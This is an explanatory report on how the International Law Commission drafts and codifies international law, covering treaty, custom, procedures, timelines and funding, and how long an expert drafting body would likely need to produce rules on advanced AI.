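# Codifying norms for advanced AI through independent expert drafting bodies

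## What does it mean for independent experts to codify international law?

Codifying international law means writing down, in precise form, the rules that states already follow as law. Governments do some of this work at diplomatic conferences, but much of it falls to independent expert drafting bodies, whose members write rules in their personal capacity and not as government delegates. The best known is the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of 34 lawyers that the General Assembly created in 1947. Its drafts bind states only if states turn them into a treaty or come to accept them as law through their own conduct. *The Work of the International Law Commission* (2012), the United Nations' official handbook on the body, lists the conventions on diplomatic relations, consular relations and the law of treaties among the treaties that began as ILC drafts.

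There is no comparable body of rules for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their near successors, whose misuse or failure could cause serious harm across borders. Whether independent experts could write such rules depends first on the kind of law involved, since treaties, customs and non-binding guidelines come about in different ways.

### Treaty, custom and soft law

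A treaty is a written agreement between states. It binds only the states that join it, so a government that dislikes the terms can stay out. Customary international law (custom) is unwritten law that arises when states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits it. Custom binds all states, including those that played no part in forming it, with a narrow exception for a state that objected while the rule was forming and kept objecting afterwards. Soft law covers declarations, guidelines, codes and other written standards meant to guide conduct without creating legal obligations.

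Soft law, meaning texts that don't bind states, sometimes becomes binding. *The role of the UN in the codification and progressive development* (Tanzi, 2023) traces several human rights treaties back to General Assembly declarations. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and negotiators used it as the basis for two binding covenants in 1966. A treaty followed the declaration on torture after nine years (1975 to 1984) and the declaration on the rights of the child after thirty (1959 to 1989).

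Judges and government lawyers have to identify customary international law from what states do and say, because nobody votes on it. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains how to do this in sixteen conclusions. A rule of custom needs two elements: a general practice among states, and opinio juris, which is states' acceptance that the practice is a matter of law and not of habit, courtesy or policy. Each element needs its own evidence. Even widespread practice is only usage if states feel free to drop it, and a belief about the law is "mere aspiration" if no practice supports it.

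The immunity of states from each other's courts illustrates both elements. If a Brazilian citizen sues France in a Brazilian court over something France did in its role as a government, the judge will normally decline to hear the case. When the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, examined this rule in 2012, it looked for practice in national judgments, statutes on immunity, and the claims and statements of governments. It found opinio juris in the fact that states claiming immunity asserted a right to it under international law, and states granting it acknowledged an obligation. By contrast, governments commonly roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but none thinks the law requires it, so the practice does not create a legal rule, however common it becomes.

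Evidence from a single state can conflict. In the same case, Italy argued that immunity did not cover the acts of armed forces during an armed conflict, and a judgment of Greece's Hellenic Supreme Court supported this argument. But a special Greek court had taken the opposite view, the Greek government had refused to enforce the judgment, and the Supreme Court had later changed its position. The ICJ considered Greek practice as a whole and treated it as evidence against Italy's argument.

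Only the conduct of states, and in certain cases that of international organisations, counts as practice that can create custom. If every leading AI developer tested its models for dangerous abilities before release for twenty years, that alone would contribute nothing to custom. Laws requiring such tests would count, and so might official protests when a developer skipped them. Other states must also know of the practice, which rules out whatever governments do with AI in secret. Silence counts as acceptance only when a state knew of the practice, had cause to react and had reasonable time to do so.

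State practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal, and the International Law Commission (ILC) declined to set a required number of states. It called for particular attention to the states most involved in an activity, such as coastal and flag states where the rule concerns navigation, while warning that this does not mean the most powerful states. There is also no minimum period. The ICJ held in 1969 that a short period does not in itself prevent a customary rule from forming. The ILC agreed, but added that some time must pass because there is no "instant custom". In principle, a customary rule on AI could therefore form within a few years. The evidence would probably accumulate slowly, because enough governments would have to act visibly and enough of them would have to treat that conduct as a legal duty or right.

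Treaties and custom also influence each other. A treaty may write down an existing custom, turn an emerging one into a definite rule, or start a practice that states come to accept as law independently of the treaty. Writing down an existing custom is codification in the plainest sense, but most of the ILC's work goes further.

### Why codification shades into lawmaking

The ILC's Statute gives it two jobs, codification and progressive development. Article 15 uses "codification" to mean formulating rules more precisely in fields that already have "extensive State practice, precedent and doctrine". "Progressive development" means preparing draft conventions on subjects that international law does not yet regulate, or on which state practice is still thin.

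The diplomats who negotiated the Statute set separate procedures for progressive development and codification. Proposals for progressive development would come from the General Assembly, other official bodies or individual governments, whereas the ILC itself would survey the field and choose topics for codification. According to Wood's *Statute of the International Law Commission*, a 2008 note from his time as a member of the ILC, the ILC soon settled on a single procedure for all its main topics. In 1996 it described the distinction as "unworkable" and suggested merging the procedures in the Statute as well, but nothing came of the suggestion. Wood also quotes an earlier historian of the ILC, Herbert Briggs, who wrote that people had seen from the start that the distinction was unsound and that it was included anyway for political reasons.

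State immunity shows why writing down existing law can also change it. Lawyers broadly agree that a foreign state has immunity for its acts as a government but not for its ordinary business deals. Anyone drafting an article on this rule must decide how it applies to a contract to buy boots for the army, which could be commercial because anyone can buy boots, or governmental because of what the boots are for. National courts have given both answers, so any clear wording changes the law for somebody. The International Law Commission (ILC) met the same problem in its 1956 report on the law of the sea, when it tried to sort its articles into codification of existing law and progressive development of new law. It gave up because several articles did not belong wholly to either category. *About the Commission*, the ILC's current description of its work, acknowledges that a topic usually involves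 both, in varying proportions.

Courts, governments and international organisations increasingly cite ILC drafts as reflections of custom. Bordin (2014) gives as one reason that the drafts do not separate codification from progressive development. Articles that propose new rules appear alongside articles that record settled law, in the same prescriptive form and under the ILC's name. The ILC sometimes flags the difference. In 2001, for example, it admitted that a duty to cooperate in ending the gravest breaches of international law might not yet exist, but it did so only in the commentary to its articles on state responsibility.

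A drafting body that confined itself to strict codification would have little to write about AI in particular, because governments have had only a few years to build up practice. It could restate older, general duties that also apply to AI, but anything more specific would mostly be progressive development, even if the body called it codification.

### From private codes to the ILC

People wanted to codify international law before any official body existed to do so. In the late 1780s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a code covering all of international law, which he expected to bring everlasting peace. He made little effort to base it on the law of the time. Later private drafters were more modest, including two learned societies founded in 1873, the Institut de Droit International and the International Law Association, and a research project begun at Harvard in 1927. According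 to the United Nations handbook, only texts that governments accept can directly become written international law, but the private drafts made the work of several diplomatic conferences easier.

Governments meanwhile held their own conferences, with uneven preparation. Delegates to the 1907 Hague Peace Conference found the lack of preparation such a problem that they asked for a committee to start preparing for the next one about two years ahead. The First World War broke out before that conference could meet.

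The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, tried again in 1924 with a committee of seventeen experts, whose task was to find subjects "sufficiently ripe" for international agreement. From five such subjects the League chose three: nationality, territorial waters, and the responsibility of states for harm to foreigners on their soil. The experts had wanted someone to prepare draft conventions in advance. The League instead had a smaller committee list the points on which governments agreed or differed, so the delegates of 47 governments who met at The Hague on 13 March 1930 had no draft treaties in front of them. They had a month. They came away with one convention and three protocols, all on nationality. On territorial waters they approved some articles provisionally, and these did influence later practice. On state responsibility they could not agree on even a single recommendation.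 (The ILC completed its own articles on state responsibility in 2001.)

The missing drafts were only part of the problem, since delegates also quarrelled over whether they were declaring existing law or making new law. In a 1931 resolution, the League's Assembly concluded that expert committees should prepare draft conventions and that governments should have more influence at every stage.

In 1945 the founders of the UN overwhelmingly rejected giving the new organisation any power to enact binding law. They gave the General Assembly the milder task of encouraging "the progressive development of international law and its codification". A committee of seventeen states met thirty times in May and June 1947 to work out how to do this. Most of its members wanted a commission of individuals with recognised competence in international law rather than government representatives. Most also wanted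 those individuals to work closely with governments and leave the final decision on each draft to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Statute of the International Law Commission (ILC) on 21 November 1947, and the ILC, which then had fifteen members, opened its first session in April 1949.

### Who appoints the drafters and who receives the text

The International Law Commission (ILC) is one of several models. The most useful way to distinguish expert groups is by who chooses their members and who, if anyone, must consider the finished text.

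| Kind of body | Who appoints the members | Who receives the text |
|---|---|---|
| The ILC | States nominate candidates and the UN General Assembly elects them | The General Assembly, whose legal committee (the Sixth Committee) debates it |
| Learned societies | The society itself, under its own rules | Courts, governments and scholars who choose to use it |
| Group convened for one manual | The institution that sponsors the manual | Mainly government legal advisers, none of whom has to respond |
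| Experts appointed by a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, which can give the text legal effect within its powers |

Members of the International Law Commission (ILC) are only partly independent of governments. They speak for themselves, but many are serving diplomats or government lawyers, and most are nominated by a state and elected by a majority vote in the General Assembly. The ILC itself fills any seat that falls vacant between elections, as it did in May 2026. These ties reduce the ILC's distance from politics but give it a great deal of access to governments, because governments comment on the drafts as they develop and must decide what to do with the result.

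Learned societies have no such audience, but tribunals can still draw on their work. In *Third report on subsidiary means for the determination of rules*, a study for the ILC, Jalloh (2025) cites a 1903 arbitration between the Netherlands and Venezuela over damage near a military attack. The umpire in that case consulted a manual by the Institut de Droit International. The International Law Association now has a committee on AI and technology law, according to *From Fragmentation to Coherence* (ITU, 2026), a conference listing from the UN's telecommunications agency.

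Some groups have an even narrower role and are convened to write a single manual. The sponsor picks the experts, they restate the law on one subject, and the group usually dissolves. The leading recent example is the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, sponsored by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Experts appointed by a regulator are the closest to government power. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, chose independent experts to chair the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Such a text can take effect quickly, but only where the regulator has authority.

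The ILC is still debating how much these differences should matter to a judge. Jalloh proposed separate provisions for bodies that states create or empower and for private groups, but the ILC's drafting committee merged them. Under the International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), the works of any body of experts serving in their personal capacity may help a court determine what the law is, although they are not themselves a source of law. The distinction between public and private bodies still matters when a judge decides how much weight to give these works. Relevant factors include any mandate the body holds, how it selected its experts, its methods, and how states received the work. On that approach, a court could consider the work of a private group on AI, but the group would start with less authority than the ILC.

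Independent experts may well write better rules for advanced AI than diplomats would, because they can consult engineers, debate a definition for as long as it needs and change their minds without instructions from their governments. But they may take too long. The International Law Commission (ILC) spent six years, from 2012 to 2018, on the sixteen conclusions in *Identification of customary international law* (2018), which deal with a familiar legal method. Jalloh's topic joined the active programme in 2022, and he hoped to finish in 2027. According to the ILC's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026), governments now have until December 2027 to send comments, which pushes completion to 2028 at the earliest. None of the topics that the ILC considered in 2026 was about AI. If it took one up next year and kept to that pace, it would finish in the early 2030s, when developers might already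 have replaced the systems it set out to cover several times over.

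## How does the International Law Commission draft articles, and how long does it take?

For most topics, the ILC begins by appointing one of its members to lead the work. That member writes reports with proposed text, the other members debate and redraft it, and governments comment. The ILC then revises the text and sends it to the General Assembly. In 2026, it completed this process for "general principles of law". That topic covers principles that national legal systems share, such as the rule that a court will not decide the same case twice, and how a judge can tell whether such a principle also applies between states.

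### Getting onto the agenda

ILC members, the secretariat, governments and the General Assembly can all suggest topics. According to the International Law Commission's *Relationship with Governments*, states rarely send proposals to the ILC directly and usually go through the Assembly. In 2016, the secretariat suggested six possible topics, including general principles of law. A member then writes a syllabus, a paper that sets out what the topic would cover and why the ILC should take it up. A working group considers the syllabus and decides whether to recommend the topic for the long-term programme, which is in effect a waiting list.

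The working group judges topics by criteria that date from 1998. A topic should reflect the needs of states, be "concrete and feasible", and be sufficiently advanced in state practice to permit codification or progressive development (International Law Commission, 2024). The ILC added that it could also look beyond traditional topics to new developments and the pressing concerns of the international community.

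AI would easily meet the test of need. Feasibility would depend on how the proposer framed the topic. "Artificial intelligence" is too broad, but a duty to warn other states about a dangerous incident might fit into a dozen articles. State practice would be the hard part, and the ILC's record here is mixed. It accepted sea-level rise as a topic when practice was still forming. According to Jalloh (2026), in *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session*, states reacted to the study by issuing declarations, which the ILC then used as evidence of practice. Jalloh, a member of the ILC, sees promise in this but "perhaps" also risks. But in 2026 the ILC gave up on a topic it had started in 2017, about who answers for a state's past wrongs when that state breaks up or merges with another. Members had pointed to a lack of consistent practice, particularly from African and Asian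 states.

A place on the long-term programme does not guarantee that the ILC will start work on a topic. In 2022 the ILC listed five topics from earlier terms that were still waiting. They included the ownership of shipwrecks, which it had identified as suitable in 1996, and the protection of personal data that crosses borders, which it had endorsed in 2006. Other topics wait only about a year. General principles of law joined the long-term programme in 2017 and the current programme, the list of topics on which work is under way, in 2018. The three topics that the ILC has started since 2025 also waited only a year.

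The ILC can attach conditions when it accepts a topic. It took up protection of the atmosphere in 2013 on the understanding that the work would not interfere with political negotiations, including those on climate change. It also excluded liability, the precautionary principle and the transfer of technology to developing countries. When it took up sea-level rise, it excluded climate change itself, causation and responsibility. Members would probably set similar limits on an AI topic, since governments discuss AI in many other forums. The questions they would be most tempted to exclude, such as who pays when an AI system causes harm abroad, may also be the ones people most want answered.

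### From first report to final text

Once a topic is on the current programme, the ILC appoints one of its members as special rapporteur to lead the work. The rapporteur gathers treaties, judgments, legislation and government statements and writes reports, often one a year, that each propose some of the text. All the members debate each report in plenary, then refer the proposals they want to pursue to the Drafting Committee, a smaller group that settles the wording.

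The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records one such round. On 6 May 2026 Mathias Forteau, the special rapporteur on non-binding agreements between states, introduced two reports. Members discussed them at seven meetings and on 19 May referred six draft conclusions to a Drafting Committee of more than twenty people. The committee reported back on 5 June, and the ILC provisionally adopted five conclusions that day. So a round can take a month, at least when the provisions are fairly general and mostly concern definitions and method.

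Every provision also needs a commentary that explains it and gives the evidence for it. The ILC splits its annual session into spring and summer halves to allow time for preparing these commentaries. In the weeks between, special rapporteurs write commentaries to the newly agreed text and the UN Secretariat translates them. The members then review and adopt them in the summer.

After several annual rounds, the ILC has a complete text, which it adopts on first reading. The text on general principles of law reached this stage in 2023, after five years. The ILC then sends the text to governments for written comments. It completed the first reading of two texts in 2026, Jalloh's own and one on disputes involving international organisations, and comments on both are due by 1 December 2027, sixteen months after the session ended. The ILC has set such long deadlines since 1958, when it decided that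 the way it obtained comments was harming its work and gave governments more time. Even so, it still reports that governments sometimes send rather little. States can also give their views orally each autumn, when the Sixth Committee debates the ILC's annual report.

On second reading, the special rapporteur reviews the comments and proposes changes, and the text goes back through plenary and the Drafting Committee. The changes can be substantial. The draft articles on state officials' immunity from prosecution in foreign courts originally listed six crimes, including genocide and torture, for which former officials could not claim immunity for their official acts. Several governments asked for a longer list, and Sierra Leone argued in writing for adding slavery and the slave trade. The Drafting Committee added both, along with the crime of aggression. The ILC later had to put the article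 to a vote.

The Drafting Committee turned down proposals to add terrorism, which has no universally accepted definition, and some other offences with similar problems. Any draft article whose meaning depended on the words "advanced AI" would face the same objection. Defining the term by computing power or test scores would be precise, but the definition might be out of date before the drafting was finished. A definition based on the potential for serious harm would last longer but leave more room for argument.

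The ILC ends its work on a topic with a recommendation to the General Assembly. For general principles of law, it asked the Assembly to take note of twelve conclusions, annex them to a resolution and publicise them. For the seventeen articles on immunity, it recommended that states negotiate a treaty "at the appropriate time". The Sixth Committee debates the result but, by long-standing practice, does not rewrite the ILC's final drafts at this stage. If states decide to negotiate a treaty, the negotiators can change the text.

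### How long topics have taken

The years in this table run from when the ILC took up the topic, or the Assembly asked it to, until the ILC finished its work. They do not include any later treaty negotiations.

| Topic | Start | ILC finished | Time taken | What the ILC produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of treaties | 1949 | 1966 | 17 years | Draft articles |
| State responsibility | 1953 | 2001 | 48 years | Articles |
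| Immunity of state officials | 2007 | 2026 | 19 years | Draft articles |
| General principles of law | 2018 | 2026 | 8 years | Draft conclusions |
| Sea-level rise | 2018 | 2025 | 7 years | Study group report |
| Crimes against diplomats | 1971 | 1972 | About 7 months | Draft articles |
| Statute for an international criminal court | 1992 | 1994 | About 20 months | Draft statute |

State responsibility, which concerns what follows when a state breaks international law, is an extreme case, with five special rapporteurs. The first concentrated on injuries to foreigners, and the ILC restarted the topic with a broader scope in the early 1960s. The last, James Crawford, took over in 1997, when a first-reading text already existed, and finished in four years. The law of treaties had four rapporteurs and immunity had three. Members serve five-year terms, so any long topic risks losing its rapporteur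 through resignation, death or failure to win re-election, and a successor may want to take a different approach.

The more recent topics that were not meant to produce a treaty went faster. General principles of law took eight years, and the ILC's conclusions on identifying customary international law took six. The sea-level group took seven years to finish a report that needed no article-by-article commentaries. Three cases are limited evidence, but it seems reasonable to expect a new topic of this kind to take six to eight years. Draft articles intended for a treaty may well take longer, especially on a subject as sensitive as the prosecution of foreign officials.

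The ILC spends little of this time drafting. In 2026 it had eleven weeks for nine topics, or a little over a week each. For the rest of the year, only the rapporteur, the secretariat and any governments preparing comments work on a topic. Even if members agreed on every word at once, a text would still normally need at least one session for each reading, with the comment period in between.

### Two quick drafts

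The ILC has sometimes worked much faster. Around 1970 armed groups in several countries began to kidnap and kill diplomats. In Guatemala, for example, kidnappers murdered the West German ambassador, Karl von Spreti, in April 1970. In July 1971 the ILC told the General Assembly that, if asked, it would prepare draft articles on the murder, kidnapping and assault of diplomats at its next session. The Assembly made the request on 3 December 1971.

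At its 1972 session the ILC had a working group, rather than a special rapporteur, prepare the whole text, and by early July the ILC had adopted twelve articles with commentaries. The central rule required a state that found a suspect on its territory either to extradite that person or to hand the case to its own prosecutors. States had just agreed to much the same rule in treaties on hijacking (1970) and on sabotage of civil aircraft (1971), so the drafters had recent models.

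The ILC sent this text to the Assembly and to governments without planning a second reading. Governments commented on the articles afterwards, first in writing and then in the Sixth Committee, which took the place of a diplomatic conference. The Committee reviewed the articles one by one and amended some of them. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 14 December 1973, less than two and a half years after the ILC's offer.

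The idea of a permanent international criminal court was much older. The ILC had considered it in 1950, and committees of government representatives produced draft statutes in 1951 and 1953, but the Assembly then shelved the project. Trinidad and Tobago revived it in 1989 by proposing a court that could try drug traffickers. The ILC discussed the idea over the next three sessions, and a working group outlined a court in 1992. On 25 November 1992 the Assembly asked for a full draft statute "as a matter of priority".

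A working group had a complete text by the summer of 1993. By then the Security Council had set up a tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, which gave the drafters both a model and a reason to hurry. States had until February 1994 to comment, roughly half the time they now get. The working group revised its text, and in July 1994 the ILC adopted a draft statute of 60 articles and recommended a conference to turn it into a treaty. The General Assembly first passed the draft to one committee of governments and then to another, and the 1998 Rome conference worked from the second committee's revised version.

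In both cases the Assembly had asked for a particular text and wanted it soon. The ILC responded by relying on working groups instead of a series of annual reports from one rapporteur, and it dropped or compressed the usual readings. The work also went faster because both texts were meant to become treaties. Drafters proposing a new treaty do not have to show that states already follow each rule, so there was less practice to collect and less to argue about. The members also had earlier work to build on. The 20 months for the court therefore understates the time it took, because it excludes the discussions of 1990 to 1992.

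For AI, states could supply the political demand and the ILC could choose the quicker procedure, but existing rules to work from would be harder to find. The drafters of 1972 could borrow a rule that states had accepted months earlier, whereas states have not yet agreed on a comparable treaty rule for, say, testing the most capable AI models. A fast draft also does not guarantee a fast treaty, since governments spent twice as long revising the court's statute as the ILC had spent writing it.

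### The funding crisis

The ILC has recently had trouble keeping even to its normal pace. The UN has run short of cash because many states have paid their contributions late or not at all. The General Assembly had planned a twelve-week ILC session for 2025, but the ILC met for only five weeks, from 28 April to 30 May, and lost the summer half. Including a smaller cut in 2024, it lost nine weeks over two years.

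The missing weeks caused a longer delay, because the ILC uses the summer half of its session to adopt commentaries. Members had agreed the wording of all twelve conclusions on general principles of law by the end of May 2025, but there was no time to translate the commentaries and no summer meeting to adopt them, so the whole text had to wait until 2026. Jalloh's own topic missed its first reading for the same reason. The special rapporteurs on three other topics had written papers, but the plenary never debated them, and each topic got a single working-group meeting instead.

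In EEAS's *EU Statements* (2025), delivered to the Sixth Committee that autumn, the European Union called the situation unprecedented and regrettable. It still commented on the reports, although the ILC had not yet debated them or taken a view.

Jalloh thinks that the ILC suffered more than comparable bodies because it has no budget of its own. It is funded from the budget of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, where a long meeting in Geneva is a conspicuous cost. Some members want a separate budget. Others have discussed a trust fund that states could pay into voluntarily. Jalloh worries that this would give wealthy states influence over the ILC, and argues that no donor should be able to earmark money for a topic or a rapporteur. The worry would be greater for a subject like AI, because some of the wealthiest states also have the most at stake.

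In December 2025 the Assembly stressed that the ILC needed twelve weeks. The UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) records that the Assembly also decided that the Secretariat should not shorten the 2026 session without first consulting the Sixth Committee's officers. The ILC met for eleven weeks in 2026 and caught up on much of the backlog, finishing two topics and completing first readings on two more. It is scheduled to meet for eleven weeks again in 2027. The crisis mostly just delayed the topics that the ILC has since completed by about a year, but another cut like the one in 2025 would similarly delay whatever the ILC was trying to finish at the time.

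### Is AI on the ILC's agenda?

Interest in AI has grown sharply elsewhere at the UN. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised it in the General Assembly's annual debate, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), compared with five delegations four years earlier. More of them spoke about AI than about climate change and human rights.

As of 2024, the ILC's long-term programme contained no AI topic. In 2025 the ILC added non-intervention in other states' affairs, obligations that a state owes to all others, and crimes against UN peacekeepers. In 2026 it added a state's right to regulate foreign investment and approved a new syllabus on when a state may apply its laws abroad. Over those two years, it moved compensation, due diligence and the obligations owed to all states to its current programme.

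The ILC topic closest to digital technology is personal data, which is still on the waiting list after twenty years. Another topic, due diligence, could matter more for AI. It concerns the care a state must take so that activities under its control do not harm other states. Its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, presented her first report in 2026. But the ILC chose this general topic to find what due diligence has in common across many fields of law.

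A state that wants the ILC to take up AI can formally request it, as Micronesia did for sea-level rise. Five members of the ILC took that request into account in the proposal that led to the study. Every government can also suggest a subject each year in the Sixth Committee, which discussed the ILC's latest report from 26 to 28 October 2026. One state's request would not bind the ILC, but it would help show that the topic met the test of need.

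The International Law Association, a private body, approved its committee on AI and technology law on 18 May 2025 and gave it a four-year mandate, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *NUS CIL Announcement* (2025). That mandate should end in 2029, about when the ILC could begin if its next members took up the subject promptly.

### A timetable for an AI topic

States have until 1 June 2027 to nominate candidates for the next ILC, and the Assembly should hold the election later that year. The new members take their seats in January 2028 and hold their first session that spring. One of them could propose an AI topic at once. The ILC's work on general principles of law is a convenient model for how long that topic would take, because the ILC also added general principles to its long-term programme in the first year of a new term.

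| Step | General principles of law | AI topic at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| ILC adds it to the long-term programme | 2017 | 2028 |
| ILC starts work and appoints a special rapporteur | 2018 | 2029 |
| First reading complete | 2023 | 2034 |
| Government comments due | December 2024 | December 2035 |
| Second reading and recommendation to the Assembly | 2026 | 2037 |

This estimate may be slightly pessimistic. Work on general principles of law lost one year when the pandemic prevented the ILC from meeting in 2020 and another to the funding crisis. Without those two delays, an AI topic would finish in 2035. It could finish in the early 2030s only if the present members started work in 2027 and went as fast as the ILC did on custom. The work could also take longer than estimated. On this estimate, the members elected for 2033 to 2037 would have to finish the second reading in their last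 year, so another lost session would leave the job to a third set of members.

The ILC's fastest projects suggest much earlier dates. If the Assembly asked for an AI draft in December 2027, the ILC would deliver it in mid-2028 if it worked as fast as it did on the diplomats draft, or in mid-2029 if it worked as fast as it did on the criminal court statute. Procedure and political will therefore account for a difference of eight or nine years, and later proposals for quicker drafting are meant to recover some of that time.

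Even one step of the ordinary procedure is slow compared with AI development. Governments have sixteen months to comment on the texts from the 2026 session. In half that time, AI models went from first beating a simple simulated computer network to breaking into the hardest one built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, in April 2026. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The models had some advantages: their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, an earlier OpenAI model had never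 succeeded on the same network.

How much this delay matters depends on what the articles say. A duty to notify other states of a dangerous incident would probably still make sense even if a government took sixteen months to consider it. But a rule requiring special precautions for any model able to break into a small company network could cover only unusual models when the ILC adopted it and ordinary ones by the time the comments arrived.

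## How can draft articles become binding law?

Draft articles can come to bind states if governments negotiate a treaty from them or if their rules become custom. Lawyers call both processes hardening, and the two often overlap. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has applied rules from a treaty that began as an ILC draft to states that had not joined the treaty. It has also treated parts of the articles on state responsibility as custom, although states have never made them a treaty.

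### The treaty route

Once the ILC has finished a draft, the General Assembly can take note of the text, adopt it in a resolution, encourage states to conclude a treaty, or call a conference to negotiate one. If a conference adopts a treaty, each government decides whether to commit its state to the terms by ratifying it. The treaty takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it.

The law of treaties, the rules on how states make and interpret agreements and when they may leave them, went through both a conference and ratification. Bordin (2014), in *Reflections of Customary International Law*, describes a disagreement between two of the ILC's rapporteurs about what form the rules should take. Gerald Fitzmaurice wanted a non-binding code, because he did not think a treaty was the right instrument for the general law about treaties. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, took the job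 only on condition that the ILC prepare a convention. In 1962 the ILC explained that it had chosen a convention because it expected one to consolidate the law more effectively than a code could, and because it wanted to let the many new states take part directly in writing the rules.

In 1969, a conference in Vienna turned the ILC's draft into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention took more than a decade to enter into force. By 2014, only 113 states had ratified it, fewer than two-thirds of the UN's members, while 187 had ratified the convention on diplomatic relations.

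The ICJ applied some of the Convention's rules as custom before the Convention was in force, in cases involving two states that had not joined it, South Africa and Iceland. In 1971, it gave an opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate until the General Assembly ended the mandate because of South Africa's breaches. The ICJ relied on the Convention's rules about ending a treaty when the other side breaks it. It held that these rules were in many respects a codification of existing custom, and noted that the conference had adopted them without a dissenting vote. In 1973, in a dispute with the United Kingdom over fishing, Iceland argued that an earlier agreement no longer bound it because circumstances had changed. The ICJ tested the argument against the Convention's article on changed circumstances, again as custom,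 and rejected it.

Bordin adds that the ICJ has rarely applied the Convention as a treaty, even between its parties, because it covers only agreements they made after joining. For most of its history, the Convention has therefore mattered in the ICJ as a written statement of custom. Governments' votes on the text still helped, because they gave judges some evidence of what states accepted.

### Three ways a text can affect custom

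Like a treaty, an expert draft can record an existing custom, help settle an emerging one or prompt a new one. Suppose experts drafted a duty to warn neighbouring states about dangerous AI incidents. If governments already gave such warnings because they believed the law required it, the draft would record existing custom. If many governments had begun to give warnings but differed over the details until they agreed on the experts' wording, the draft would help settle an emerging custom. If hardly any government gave warnings until the draft appeared, but states then took up the practice and came to see it as an obligation, the draft would have prompted a new custom.

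The ICJ considered all three possibilities in its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment. West Germany was in dispute with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the seabed. A 1958 convention, also based on an ILC draft, provided that if neighbours could not agree, and no special circumstances justified another line, the boundary should run at an equal distance from both coasts. West Germany's coast curves inwards, so equidistant lines would have narrowed its share from both sides. West Germany had signed but not ratified the convention, so Denmark and the Netherlands had to show that the equidistance rule had become custom.

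They failed on all three grounds. The conference had adopted the article "almost unchanged from the draft of the International Law Commission" (ILC), so the ICJ looked at why the ILC had proposed it and found that it had done so with considerable hesitation and partly as an experiment. The convention also let states opt out of this article when they joined, which would be odd if the rule already bound everyone. On this evidence, the article neither recorded an existing custom nor settled an emerging one.

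The remaining argument was that states had made the rule into custom after 1958. The ICJ accepted that this could happen, but set demanding tests. The provision had to be the kind of rule that could apply generally. State practice had to be "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests the rule particularly affected. States also had to act in a way that showed they believed the law required it. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the equidistance method. But more than half of the states involved had joined the convention or were about to, so they may have been applying the treaty. The ICJ found no evidence that the others had felt obliged to use the method.

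The ILC was open about its doubts over the equidistance rule, and the court counted them against the rule in its judgment more than a decade later. If a drafting body labels an AI rule as experimental, a court will find it harder to treat the rule as existing law, so drafters who want influence have a reason to leave the label off even when they have doubts.

### State responsibility: influence without a treaty

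The ILC's articles on state responsibility are the best example of a text that gained legal force without becoming a treaty. A state is responsible under them if it breaches an obligation through conduct that the law counts as its own. It must then stop and make up for any harm by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. The articles do not list the obligations, so the same 59 provisions can apply to a broken trade agreement or to torture. Paddeu and Tams (2022), in *Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve*, argue that this generality was essential to the project's success. A code of every duty that states owe would have been nearly impossible to write and would have needed constant revision.

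As the ILC finished its work in 2001, members debated whether to recommend a treaty. Opponents feared that a diplomatic conference would reopen hard-won compromises, such as those on countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state comply with the law). They also worried about "reverse codification", in which low ratification of a treaty might lead people to doubt rules previously accepted as custom. At the suggestion of James Crawford, the last rapporteur, the ILC asked the Assembly to take note of the articles and consider a conference later. The Assembly took note of them in December 2001.

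Courts used the articles anyway. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, Second Edition* (2023) records 453 instances in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the articles or their commentaries up to 31 January 2022. The count starts in 1973, so it includes references to earlier drafts.

An update, the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025), covers 88 new cases from the three years to January 2025 and some older decisions that had come to light late. It counts cases, each of which can contain several references, so its figure should not be added to a count of references. A better comparison is with the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2017), which found 163 cases in the fifteen years to January 2016, or about 11 a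 year, compared with about 29 a year in the latest period. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but interest does not seem to be fading.

Many of these cases concern whether a state is responsible for what somebody else did. During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Cossacks who were helping the police keep order attacked a group performing music. In a 2023 judgment on the attack, the European Court of Human Rights referred to the ILC's article on people who exercise government powers without being part of the government. The court saw Russia's invitation to the Cossacks and its close control over them as weighty grounds for holding Russia responsible.

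Governments borrow from the articles too. In May, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft General Assembly resolution on climate change that referred to "restitution, compensation and satisfaction", the same three forms of reparation as in the articles. Such borrowing may be better evidence of acceptance than a tribunal's citation, because customary law depends on what states themselves do and accept as law.

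### How the necessity article hardened

The article on necessity began to gain legal force while it was still a draft. Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency. Roberto Ago, the ILC's second rapporteur on state responsibility, proposed a version in 1980, and the ILC provisionally adopted it as draft article 33. A state could plead necessity only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest against grave and imminent danger, and if the breach did not seriously damage an essential interest of the state to which it owed the obligation. A state that had helped to cause the emergency could not plead necessity.

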